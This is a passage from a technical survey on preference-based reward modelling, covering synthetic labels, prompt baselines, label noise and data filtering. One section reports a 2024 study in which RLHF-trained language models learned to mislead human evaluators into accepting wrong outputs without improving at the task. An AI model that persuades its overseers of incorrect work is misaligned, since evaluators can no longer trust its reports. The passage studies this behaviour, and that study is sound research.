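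The mixture was the better training set once the team gave each pair its own weight. They calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's error on a small, trusted set of preferences, then adjusted the weights to reduce that error. So the synthetic labels were useful, but only when the team had trusted labels to help decide how much weight to give each one.

Driss and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model with more features than examples, that later training on correct labels may not undo the damage from wrong synthetic labels. In their example, the synthetic labels are off by $\delta$ on half of the inputs. After training on these and then on a few correct labels, the expected squared error stays above a multiple of $\delta^2$, however many synthetic examples there are. Using the correct labels to select good synthetic examples instead removes the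 error in the limit, but the proof assumes a perfect search over all possible selections.

### How much evidence synthetic labels add

Liu and colleagues expanded the original 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million by reusing the same responses and labelling the extra pairs with a rule, so the extra pairs contain no new human judgements. Treating all 2.4 million as independent observations would make the standard errors too small, about half as large as with the original 700,000.

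Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, show how to count synthetic labels properly when the goal is to evaluate models rather than train them. Suppose people have labelled $n$ comparisons, a language model has labelled those and $N$ more, and the goal is to estimate the share of people who prefer chatbot A. With human labels $y_i$ and synthetic labels $\tilde y_i$, each 1 for A and 0 for B, the estimate is

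$$\hat p = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - \lambda \tilde y_i\big).$$

The first sum covers the comparisons with only synthetic labels, and the second corrects for the bias in those labels. Suppose the language model picks A in 72% of the comparisons that only it labeled. In the comparisons that people also labeled, it picks A in 70% and people pick A in 60%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is then 0.72 + (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.62, or 62%. Setting $\lambda$ to zero ignores the synthetic labels, which is right if they are useless. The same approach works for Bradley–Terry rankings.

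The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between human and synthetic labels. With the best $\lambda$ and unlimited synthetic labels, $n$ human labels are as informative as $n/(1 - \rho^2)$ human labels alone. In Boyeau and colleagues' test on image classifiers, the gain was about 50%, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.58. At a correlation of 0.3, even unlimited synthetic labels help only as much as 10% more human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that language models' preferences correlate only weakly with people's, so an estimator of this kind improved only marginally. Identifying the comparisons on which models and people tend to agree worked better.

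The correction needs human labels on the same kind of comparison, but the borrowed-answer method has none for its new pairs, so it cannot measure how often its rules are wrong.

### Borrowed answers and prompt difficulty

Borrowed answers may look like a way to compare prompts, since the two responses come from different ones. But the model judges both against the same prompt. Let $x_1$ ask for the product of 7 and 8 and $x_2$ for a proof of a hard theorem, with good responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. The new pairs teach the model that

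$$r(x_1, y_1) > r(x_1, y_2) \quad \text{and} \quad r(x_2, y_2) > r(x_2, y_1).$$

Adding 10 to every score on the multiplication prompt changes neither inequality. None of these pairs compares $r(x_1, y_1)$ with $r(x_2, y_2)$, so we can't use them to find either prompt's baseline or to put the two good answers on the same scale of human preference. Doing that would require human judgements across prompts.

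The synthetic comparisons also provide no information about label sensitivity, because the rule ranks the proof above the multiplication answer whether or not an annotator could tell a valid proof from an invalid one. Recognizing that "56" does not prove a theorem is much easier than finding the mistake in a proof.

Rewritten responses can give a reward model more information about hard prompts. If a language model inserts an error into a correct proof, the original can be labeled as better without relying on an annotator to follow the argument. But this method requires a correct proof, and developers are less likely to have one for harder prompts.

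## Why a shared difficulty cancels when both responses answer one prompt

A hard prompt can make every answer to it worse. In the classical models, however, the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their utilities. If the prompt's difficulty lowers both utilities by the same amount, that amount cancels in the subtraction and does not affect which answer the annotator is likely to prefer.

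### Removing the baseline from each formula

Split the utility of a response into the prompt baseline and the response's own quality, $u(x, y) = m(x) + v(x, y)$. The Bradley–Terry probability becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(A \succ B \mid x) &= \sigma\big(u(x, A) - u(x, B)\big) \\
&= \sigma\big([m(x) + v(x, A)] - [m(x) + v(x, B)]\big) \\
&= \sigma\big(v(x, A) - v(x, B)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

For Thurstone's model, let $D$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. Then

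$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{[m(x) + v(x, A)] - [m(x) + v(x, B)]}{D}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v(x, A) - v(x, B)}{D}\right).$$

The subtraction works for any other noise too, provided that its distribution doesn't depend on the baseline. In the Plackett–Luce model, the baseline multiplies the top and bottom of every factor by $e^{m(x)}$:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{m(x) + v(x, y_j)}}{\sum_{l \ge j} e^{m(x) + v(x, y_l)}} = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{m(x)}\, e^{v(x, y_j)}}{e^{m(x)} \sum_{l \ge j} e^{v(x, y_l)}} = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{v(x, y_j)}}{\sum_{l \ge j} e^{v(x, y_l)}}.$$

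Suppose an easy prompt has a baseline of +3 and a hard one has a baseline of −2. On both prompts, response A has a quality of 1.0 and response B has a quality of 0.2.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility of A | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Utility of B | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| Exponential of A's utility | 54.6 | 0.368 |
| Exponential of B's utility | 24.5 | 0.165 |
| Probability that A wins, Bradley–Terry | 0.69 | 0.69 |
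| Probability that A wins, Thurstone | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The exponentials are about 148 times as large on the easy prompt, but the ratio of A's to B's is the same. If we add a third response, C, with quality −0.5, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.40 on both prompts. Difficulty that is shared in this way can't bias same-prompt labels, however large it is.

### Blocks and matched pairs

Agricultural researchers use the same idea when they test varieties of wheat. They divide a field into blocks of similar soil, plant several varieties in each block, and compare yields only within blocks. Rich soil raises every yield in its block, so it doesn't favour any variety. Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 under the title "Rank analysis of incomplete block designs". A block is incomplete if it is too small to hold every variety, and a pair is the smallest block that allows a comparison.

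If a chatbot leaderboard is compared to a crop trial, the prompts are the blocks and the chatbots are the varieties. The annotator is also part of the block, so a generous mood applies to both responses and has no effect on which one wins.

Epidemiologists do something similar when they match each patient with a healthy person of the same age and town, then fit a conditional logistic regression. To see the connection, suppose annotators judged each answer separately and called it acceptable with probability $\sigma(u)$. If these judgements are independent, then among pairs with exactly one acceptable answer, the probability that it is A is

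$$\frac{\sigma(u_A)[1 - \sigma(u_B)]}{\sigma(u_A)[1 - \sigma(u_B)] + \sigma(u_B)[1 - \sigma(u_A)]} = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \sigma(v_A - v_B).$$

When exactly one answer is acceptable, the probability that it is A is again the Bradley–Terry probability. In the example, exactly one answer is acceptable in 5.6% of pairs on the easy prompt and 33% on the hard one, but A is the acceptable answer in 69% of those pairs on both prompts.

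The information about difficulty is in the pairs where both answers are acceptable or neither is. Both answers are acceptable 94% of the time on the easy prompt and 4% on the hard one. Keeping only the pairs with exactly one acceptable answer discards this difference, and so does asking annotators which answer is better.

Statisticians accept the loss because estimating a separate baseline for every pair biases the estimated gap. Suppose two chatbots differ by 0.8 on every prompt and annotators judge one answer from each. Because each baseline is estimated from only two judgements, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap approaches 1.6 as the number of prompts grows.

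The same limit applies if utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the regression model that Sun and colleagues trace to Springall. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its length, has the same value for both responses and cancels when we subtract their utilities, so we can't estimate its weight from same-prompt labels. We can still use those labels to estimate how a prompt's length changes the value of a feature that differs between the responses, such as a worked example.

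### One free constant per prompt

The baseline $m(x)$ is not identifiable from same-prompt comparisons because it has no effect on the labels. Same-prompt data on 10,000 prompts leave 10,000 free constants, one for each prompt, whereas an ordinary leaderboard has only one.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

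$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x).$$

They prove that equivalent rewards give every ranking of responses to a prompt the same probability under Plackett–Luce, and therefore under Bradley–Terry. The proof is the cancellation above with $f(x)$ in place of $m(x)$. They describe the problem as well known.

In the example, subtracting 5 from both scores on the easy prompt and adding 5 to both on the hard one swaps the two prompts' scores. The easy prompt's answers now score −1.0 and −1.8, and the hard prompt's score 4.0 and 3.2. The new scores fit any set of same-prompt labels exactly as well as the old ones.

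Training a reward model doesn't directly determine the constants either. The loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down equally hard, so it doesn't directly change their average. The average still moves because all scores depend on the same network weights, but its final value depends on the starting model and the rest of the training data.

Standard tests of reward models don't detect the problem. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model orders both pairs correctly, so its same-prompt accuracy is 100%. But a chosen response drawn at random from the two pairs outscores an independently drawn rejected response only three times out of four, because the chosen response that scores 1 falls below the rejected response that scores 100.

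### When the missing zero point matters

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) sort the uses of a reward model by whether adding a constant to every score on one prompt changes the result. The table extends their list to training and to combinations of several reward models.

| Use of the scores | Effect of a constant on one prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting which of two answers to a prompt wins | None |
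| Picking the best of several answers to a prompt | None |
| Comparing two chatbots' average scores on identical prompts | None, because both averages shift equally |
| Training on scores normalized within each prompt | None |
| Training with a penalty for drifting from a reference model | None on the optimum, but single steps can be noisier |
| Taking the lowest or median score from several reward models | Can change the choice, if the models have different constants |
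| Accepting every answer above one threshold | Changes which answers pass |
| Keeping the top-scoring 30% of a dataset | Changes which answers remain |

Normalizing within a prompt means subtracting the average score of several responses to it, which removes the constant exactly. The result for training with a penalty is Rafailov and colleagues' second lemma. In the formula for the best language model, which the derivation of direct preference optimization also uses, the factor containing $f(x)$ cancels:

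$$\pi_{r'}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\tau}\, e^{f(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y')/\tau}\, e^{f(x)/\tau}} = \pi_r(y \mid x).$$

The constants can still affect how training reaches this optimum. Suppose the language model currently produces A and B equally often on the easy prompt, and a simple training step samples one answer and adjusts the odds in proportion to its score. With scores of 4.0 and 3.2, sampling A shifts the log-odds by 2.0 towards A, and sampling B shifts them by 1.6 away from A, so the average shift is 0.2 towards A. If 3.6 is subtracted from both scores, they become 0.4 and −0.4, and either sample shifts the log-odds by exactly 0.2 towards A. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this sampling noise can make training unstable. Developers usually reduce it by subtracting an estimate of the prompt's typical score.

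Combining reward models is the surprising case, since the constants can matter even within one prompt. Developers sometimes use the lowest or median score from several models to guard against errors in any one of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that these statistics are meaningless if each model has its own constant. Suppose three models score A and B as follows:

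| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Model 3 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Lowest score | −2.1 | −1.9 |

B wins when each answer is judged by its lowest score, although models 1 and 2 each score A higher by 0.8 and model 3 scores B higher by only 0.2. Model 3 decides the result because its scores are low overall. If each model's two scores averaged zero, the lowest scores would be −0.1 for A and −0.4 for B, and A would win. Averaging the three models' scores avoids the problem, because their constants then add the same amount to both answers.

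Thresholds are a more common danger. A developer might send a question to a human expert whenever its best answer scores below zero. The hard question would go to the expert under the original scores, but the easy one would go under the equivalent scores in which the two prompts' positions are swapped.

### Choosing a zero point

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

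$$\eta\,\big(r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r)\big)^2,$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\eta$ a small positive number. The penalty pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. *ToolRM* (2025) uses the same penalty for reward models that judge how language models call external software. Xu and colleagues use a version of it so that they can apply one threshold per user across prompts, to guess whether that user would like a response nobody has labelled. In their example, both pairs of scores become 0.5 and −0.5.

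Centring makes the scores consistent but doesn't recover the baseline, because it gives a pair of excellent answers the same average as a pair of useless ones. Direct preference optimization also fixes the constants by convention. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that can be written as $\tau \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and $\tau = 1$, this reward is 0.32 for A and −0.48 for B on both the easy and the hard prompt. The reward compares an answer with what the reference model would typically write for that prompt.

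Removing differences between prompts can also make the scores less useful for selecting responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated four responses to each prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They scored all 1,512 responses with six public reward models and selected each model's top-scoring 30%. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the same model's average score for twelve other responses to the prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

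The raw scores therefore contained useful information about differences between prompts. This was true even of the three models trained on comparisons alone, which included the two with the largest losses. The result is consistent with the lemma, because the training loss leaves each prompt's constant free. But a network with shared weights doesn't set those constants at random. If it learns from same-prompt pairs that correct answers beat incorrect ones, it will probably also give low scores on a hard prompt where every answer is incorrect. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. It also requires correctness to matter as much between prompts as within them, which same-prompt labels can't confirm.

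Evidence also suggests that much of the variation in scores between prompts does not reflect quality. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, between 34% and 64% of the variation in the six models' scores lay between prompts, compared with essentially none of the variation in the human ratings. Annotators rated the responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt one after another, which may have led them to rate the responses relative to each other. A threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models, though some of that increase may reflect better responses in the later dataset.

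Ratings provide the information that comparisons lack. If $e_j$ is the difference between the score and the rating of response $j$, the average squared error over $n$ responses to a prompt splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average difference, $\bar r$ the average score and $\bar h$ the average rating. The first part ignores a constant added to all the scores, but the second penalizes it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on both parts, on the first part only, and on both parts with the average ratings shuffled among prompts. On new prompts, the average ratings of the top-scoring 30% were 3.35, 3.23 and 3.23. The model trained on the first part alone was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%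 for the model trained on both. A developer who tested only same-prompt accuracy would have picked the worse model for filtering data.

It is less clear that better filtering leads to better language models. The two researchers also trained small language models on data selected by raw scores and by centred scores. The two selections differed substantially, but neither of two automated judges preferred either resulting model. The test was too imprecise to show that the models were equally good.

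### What does not cancel

The baseline cancels because it adds the same amount to both utilities. Suppose instead that a hard prompt lowers A's utility by $a(x)$ and B's by $b(x)$. Then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(v_A - v_B - [a(x) - b(x)]\big),$$

and only the part of the loss that A and B have in common disappears. If A loses 2 points and B loses 1, the gap changes from 0.8 to −0.2, and A's chance of winning falls from 69% to 45%. This need not be a bias. If B really is the better answer to the hard prompt, annotators are right to prefer it.

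Difficulty doesn't cancel when it changes how reliably people judge, because it then changes how strongly their labels depend on the difference in utility between the two responses. In Sun and colleagues' analysis of annotation errors, the share of correct labels on a prompt likewise depends on the annotators' ability and on how widely the responses' utilities vary, but not on their average utility. A bias towards the more fluent or confident answer also doesn't cancel, because it favours one response over the other.

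A shared difficulty cancels only if it subtracts the same amount from both utilities. If a hard prompt halves both utilities, it also halves the gap between them, and A's chance of winning falls from 69% to 60%, just as it would if label sensitivity halved.

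## Hard prompts, noisy labels and mistaken judges

A prompt can also make its responses hard to judge. For example, few annotators can check two proofs of a difficult theorem. This difficulty lowers the label sensitivity $s(x)$, the factor that multiplies the utility gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike a low prompt baseline, it does not cancel when both responses answer the same prompt.

### What low sensitivity does to labels and scores

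Suppose A's utility is 0.8 higher than B's.

| Sensitivity | Labels that favour A | Gap an ordinary reward model learns | Labels needed for a 95% chance that the majority favours A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 83% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.8 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.4 | about 67 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 0.2 | about 270 |

An ordinary reward model has no sensitivity term, so low sensitivity affects it much as random labelling errors do. The learned gap between two responses shrinks, but their order is still right on average. Halving the sensitivity roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to find that order.

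The order can go wrong when a network shares its weights across prompts. Suppose rigour is worth 2 points and a friendly tone 1. In the training data, rigour differs only between answers to hard prompts, where $s(x) = 0.25$, and tone differs only between answers to easy prompts, where $s(x) = 1$. The network learns a weight of 0.5 for rigour and 1 for tone. It then scores a friendly answer 0.5 higher than a rigorous one, although the rigorous one is better by 1 point. Only labels on pairs where one answer is more rigorous and the other is friendlier would reveal the mistake.

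### A small gap or a noisy judge?

We can estimate only the product of sensitivity and gap from the labels, so a gap of 0.2 with a sensitivity of 1 looks the same as a gap of 0.8 with a sensitivity of 0.25. Adding a third response to the prompt doesn't separate the two, because the same sensitivity multiplies every gap on that prompt.

Even the product takes many labels per pair to measure, and most preference datasets have only one. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how many labels a pair needs to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share of people who prefer A. If the true share is between 30% and 70%, it needs 81 to 97 labels for 95% confidence and 28 to 34 for 75% confidence.

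### Scores with a spread

One response to the problem is to let a reward model express doubt. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, replaced the single score with a distribution of possible scores. They were interested in "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as her income or the instructions she received. In one version, the network gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation, written $\sigma$ with a subscript as in Thurstone's law. The loss when A wins is

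$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's law without correlation between the two noise terms. If the scores for both responses to a prompt have the same standard deviation, label sensitivity is inversely proportional to that standard deviation. A second version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores instead of assuming a normal distribution.

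They tested both on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response for some pairs and the less harmful one for others, but the network's input did not show which instruction applied. The team estimated how much of the variation in utility the text could explain. For the version with means and standard deviations, the text explained 89% on the helpfulness labels, 77% on the harmlessness labels and only 53% on the mixture, so the spread did reflect the conflict between the two instructions.

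The spread was also useful for safety. The team paired a harmful answer with a safe one for each of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The version with a list of scores did so 32.1% of the time when the team compared average scores, but only 13.4% of the time when they compared scores at the first percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either method, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

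A conflict between instructions differs from a hard prompt, however, and such a model can learn only a limited amount from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by average utility if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. Without such conditions, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons. For instance, if 80% of annotators prefer A by 0.1 points and 20% prefer B by 5 points, B is better by 0.92 points on average, but A wins 80% of the comparisons.

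### Anchors

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out a more basic problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Adding a constant to all the means, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every preference probability unchanged. If comparisons are only between responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant and multiplier. Whether hard prompts have larger standard deviations than easy ones therefore cannot be determined from the labels, and any difference in the network's estimates comes from how it generalizes.

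Their solution is to add two coarse labels to each response: whether it meets a low standard $t_1$ and whether it meets a high standard $t_2$. They call these labels anchors. A response meets standard $t_k$ with probability

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - t_k}{\sigma_y}\right),$$

where $\sigma_y$ is its standard deviation. Let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ be the matching point on the normal curve. There are now two equations for two unknowns, and their solution is

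$$\sigma_y = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + \sigma_y z_1.$$

In the following example, the standards are at −1 and +1.

| | Small gap, steady judges | Large gap, noisy judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means of A and B | 0.4 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Standard deviation of each | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A is preferred to B | 71% | 71% |
| A meets the low standard | 99.7% | 96.4% |
| A meets the high standard | 11.5% | 42.1% |

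We can distinguish the two columns using the anchors, but not using comparisons. In the second column, $z_1 = 1.8$ and $z_2 = -0.2$, so the standard deviation is $2/2.0 = 1$ and the mean is $-1 + 1.8 = 0.8$. With only one anchor, we would have one equation for these two unknowns. The method also needs each standard to mean the same thing on every prompt. If annotators mark responses to hard prompts leniently, the calculation will overestimate how good those responses are.

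Fang and colleagues used a public reward model or a DeepSeek language model, rather than people, to score each response, then turned the scores into anchors by cutting them at two percentiles. For the comparisons, they used datasets with several judgements per pair and trained on the share of votes for each response. A vote of three to one gives a target of 75%, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.1. Training on the majority verdict alone would push the gap up without limit.

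The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. PPE-P is a second benchmark, based on human preferences.

| Training data and model | RewardBench (%) | PPE-P (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry | 71.7 | 59.3 |
| MultiPref, mean and variance | 73.2 | 57.7 |
| MultiPref, mean and variance with DeepSeek V4 Flash anchors | 80.4 | 58.2 |
| HelpSteer3, Bradley–Terry | 79.4 | 60.9 |
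| HelpSteer3, mean and variance | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| HelpSteer3, mean and variance with DeepSeek V4 Flash anchors | 83.8 | 61.4 |

Adding a variance without anchors made little difference. Anchors improved RewardBench scores by 4 to 9 points over Bradley–Terry, but barely helped on PPE-P, where plain Bradley–Terry did better on one of the two datasets. Some of the improvement probably comes from extra information in the anchors rather than from identifiability, since they include a strong model's judgment of each response, which the models without anchors lacked.

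The experiment also doesn't match the theorem, which assumes that anchors and preferences share the same noise. A scorer that gives each response one fixed grade can't show how much people disagree about that response, so the learned variance may partly reflect how hard the grade is to predict. Using anchors from several human annotators would be a better test.

### Ranking the comparisons themselves

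Annotators' behavior may also reveal how strong their preferences are. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some annotators decide quickly on every comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides comparisons into groups called strata, for instance one per annotator, and uses response times only to rank comparisons within a group.

The comparisons become the items in a Plackett–Luce ranking. Let $\Delta_j$ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the comparison with the $j$-th strongest preference, out of $k$ in the group. The loss is

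$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1 + \sum_{l \ge j} e^{\Delta_l}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always ranks last. Ranking it last pushes the real gaps above zero, so the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. With only one comparison in the group, the formula is the ordinary reward-model loss.

Suppose an annotator takes 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another. If the model gives the first a gap of 1.7 and the second a gap of 0.5, the observed ranking has probability 0.42. If the gaps are swapped, the probability is 0.17. The ordinary loss is the same in both cases.

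In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times did not help on the MultiPref dataset, in which four annotators judged each comparison. They suspect the times were uninformative because annotators also had to record the strength of each preference and their reasons for it. Using annotators' own ratings of each preference as slight or clear raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

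Agreement among the four annotators worked better, raising the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points and matching Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. The team ranked comparisons by agreement without dividing them into strata.

Agreement still depends on both sensitivity and utility. If annotators split three to one over two proofs because the proofs are hard to follow, ResponseRank treats the preference as weak, even if one proof is valid and the other worthless. That may be the right way to handle an uncertain label, but it doesn't recover the difference in utility between the proofs. Ranking comparisons only against others of similar difficulty might help. Kaufmann and colleagues mention text complexity as one possible basis for grouping comparisons into strata.

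### How much the noise varies

Estimates of label noise differ widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags labels conflicting with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
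| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flag is a reason to suspect a label, not proof that it is wrong. The method may also have raised the figures considerably. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 pairs, but Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, so they seem to have classified each response separately, which would produce many flags even if every label were correct.

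Suppose the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution of quality. In a quarter of pairs, both responses are below the median, including the winner, and in another quarter both are above it, including the loser. A perfect judge that rated each response against the median would therefore disagree with the labels on 25% of responses. If quality is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, because some prompts get better answers than others, the share rises to 33%. A program that checks responses one at a time can flag differences in prompt baselines as label errors, even though those differences can't distort a comparison.

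Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, sorted 512 pairs by the gap between the two responses' predicted scores, and asked GPT-4 to judge each pair 12 times. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, and on more than half of those in the fifth with the largest gaps. In the fifth with the largest gaps, its verdicts agreed with 83% of the original labels. Small predicted gaps seem to go with unstable judgements. But repeated answers from GPT-4 are a poor measure of how much people would disagree, and a small predicted gap could mean either that the responses are similar or that sensitivity to their differences is low.

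Pan and colleagues say that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement, but they don't measure this. None of the studies above sorts prompts by difficulty and then measures how often people disagree.

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues sorted common misconceptions by difficulty and asked people to choose between a truthful answer and one that agreed with the misconception. People usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This could mean that people are less sensitive to differences in answer quality on harder prompts, or that the wrong answers became more persuasive.

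A direct test of whether prompt difficulty affects preference labels would need an independent measure of difficulty and several annotators per pair. It would also have to compare pairs with similar gaps in quality, because annotators disagree about near-identical answers however hard the prompt is. MultiPref has several labels per pair but would still need a measure of difficulty and a way to match pairs by quality gap.

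### When judges share a mistake

A bias that annotators share, such as a taste for fluent answers, can cost the better answer its majority, and this happens more easily on hard prompts. Suppose A is a correct but clumsy answer and B is wrong but fluent. A's utility is 0.8 higher, and fluency shifts annotators towards B by 0.4:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(0.8\,s(x) - 0.4\big).$$

On an easy prompt with $s(x) = 1$, 60% of annotators choose A. On a hard prompt with $s(x) = 0.25$, only 45% do. The annotators like fluency equally on both prompts, but on the hard one they are less able to see what is wrong with B. Difficulty can therefore bias labels that compare two responses to the same prompt.

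The next table gives the probability that a majority of annotators favours A.

| Labels on the pair | Easy prompt, fluency bias | Hard prompt, no bias | Hard prompt, fluency bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The two hard-prompt columns look much alike with one label, but with a thousand labels the majority is almost certainly right in one column and almost certainly wrong in the other.

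Training against human judgement can make this problem worse. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, on questions about long passages and on programming tasks. After training, the models were better at convincing people they were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks.

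The kinds of task stayed the same, so this was a change in the outputs rather than in prompt difficulty. Because participants judged outputs one at a time, the experiment doesn't measure how often they would have picked the wrong output from a pair. It does show that sensitivity and bias depend on the model that wrote the responses as well as on the prompt, so labels collected on an early model may understate how misleading a later one will be.

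Most remedies for random noise don't correct shared mistakes, and some could make them worse. If four annotators all prefer a convincing wrong answer, ResponseRank treats their agreement as a strong preference. Anchors from the same annotators would contain the same error.

Pan and colleagues' training method, SelectiveRM, ignores labels that conflict with those on similar responses. When they flipped 20% of the labels in HelpSteer, SelectiveRM reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. But if annotators make the same mistake on all similar responses, the labels don't conflict, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail when noise has a systematic pattern. Correcting such mistakes requires better judgement, for example from experts with enough time or from tests that run the code.

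### Whether to keep hard examples

A pair can be easy for people to judge but hard for a model to learn, or the reverse. A patient annotator can check which of two answers has exactly 100 words, but a small network may struggle to learn the rule. If annotators can't follow two proofs and always pick the longer one, their labels are unreliable, but a network will learn them quickly.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Chengqian Gao and colleagues studied examples that are hard for models to learn. Models learned preference examples in a similar order across training runs, so some examples seem to be consistently harder than others. The hardest examples reduced performance for four language models on two datasets, although higher-capacity models could handle harder examples. Removing the hardest examples before direct preference optimization raised win rates on AlpacaEval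 2 by 9% to 16%.

Lin and colleagues removed the pairs with the smallest score gaps, reasoning that a pair on which people would split 55:45 enters the training data as a clear win for one side. They found these pairs using a reward model trained on all the pairs, then trained a new reward model without them. They then trained language models against each reward model and used GPT-4 to compare the language models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data.

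| Language model | Win rate, all pairs (%) | Best win rate after filtering (%) | Pairs kept (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 69.9 | 40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 89.8 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 75.0 | 50 |

These results come from the best of several filtering levels for each model, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Still, filtering beat random samples of the same size at nearly every level. Lin and colleagues report that keeping 50% to 60% of the pairs works best, and suggest that stricter filtering leaves only simple preferences to learn from. Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps were less than 50% accurate.

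The theory behind the filter is less convincing. It assumes that the recorded winner is always the response that most people would choose. If the label is one random person's choice, then 45% of the close pairs have the opposite label, and these errors average out over many similar pairs. The filtered reward models were also about as accurate on test pairs as the others, but they were more confident, which is an improvement only if the others were underconfident.

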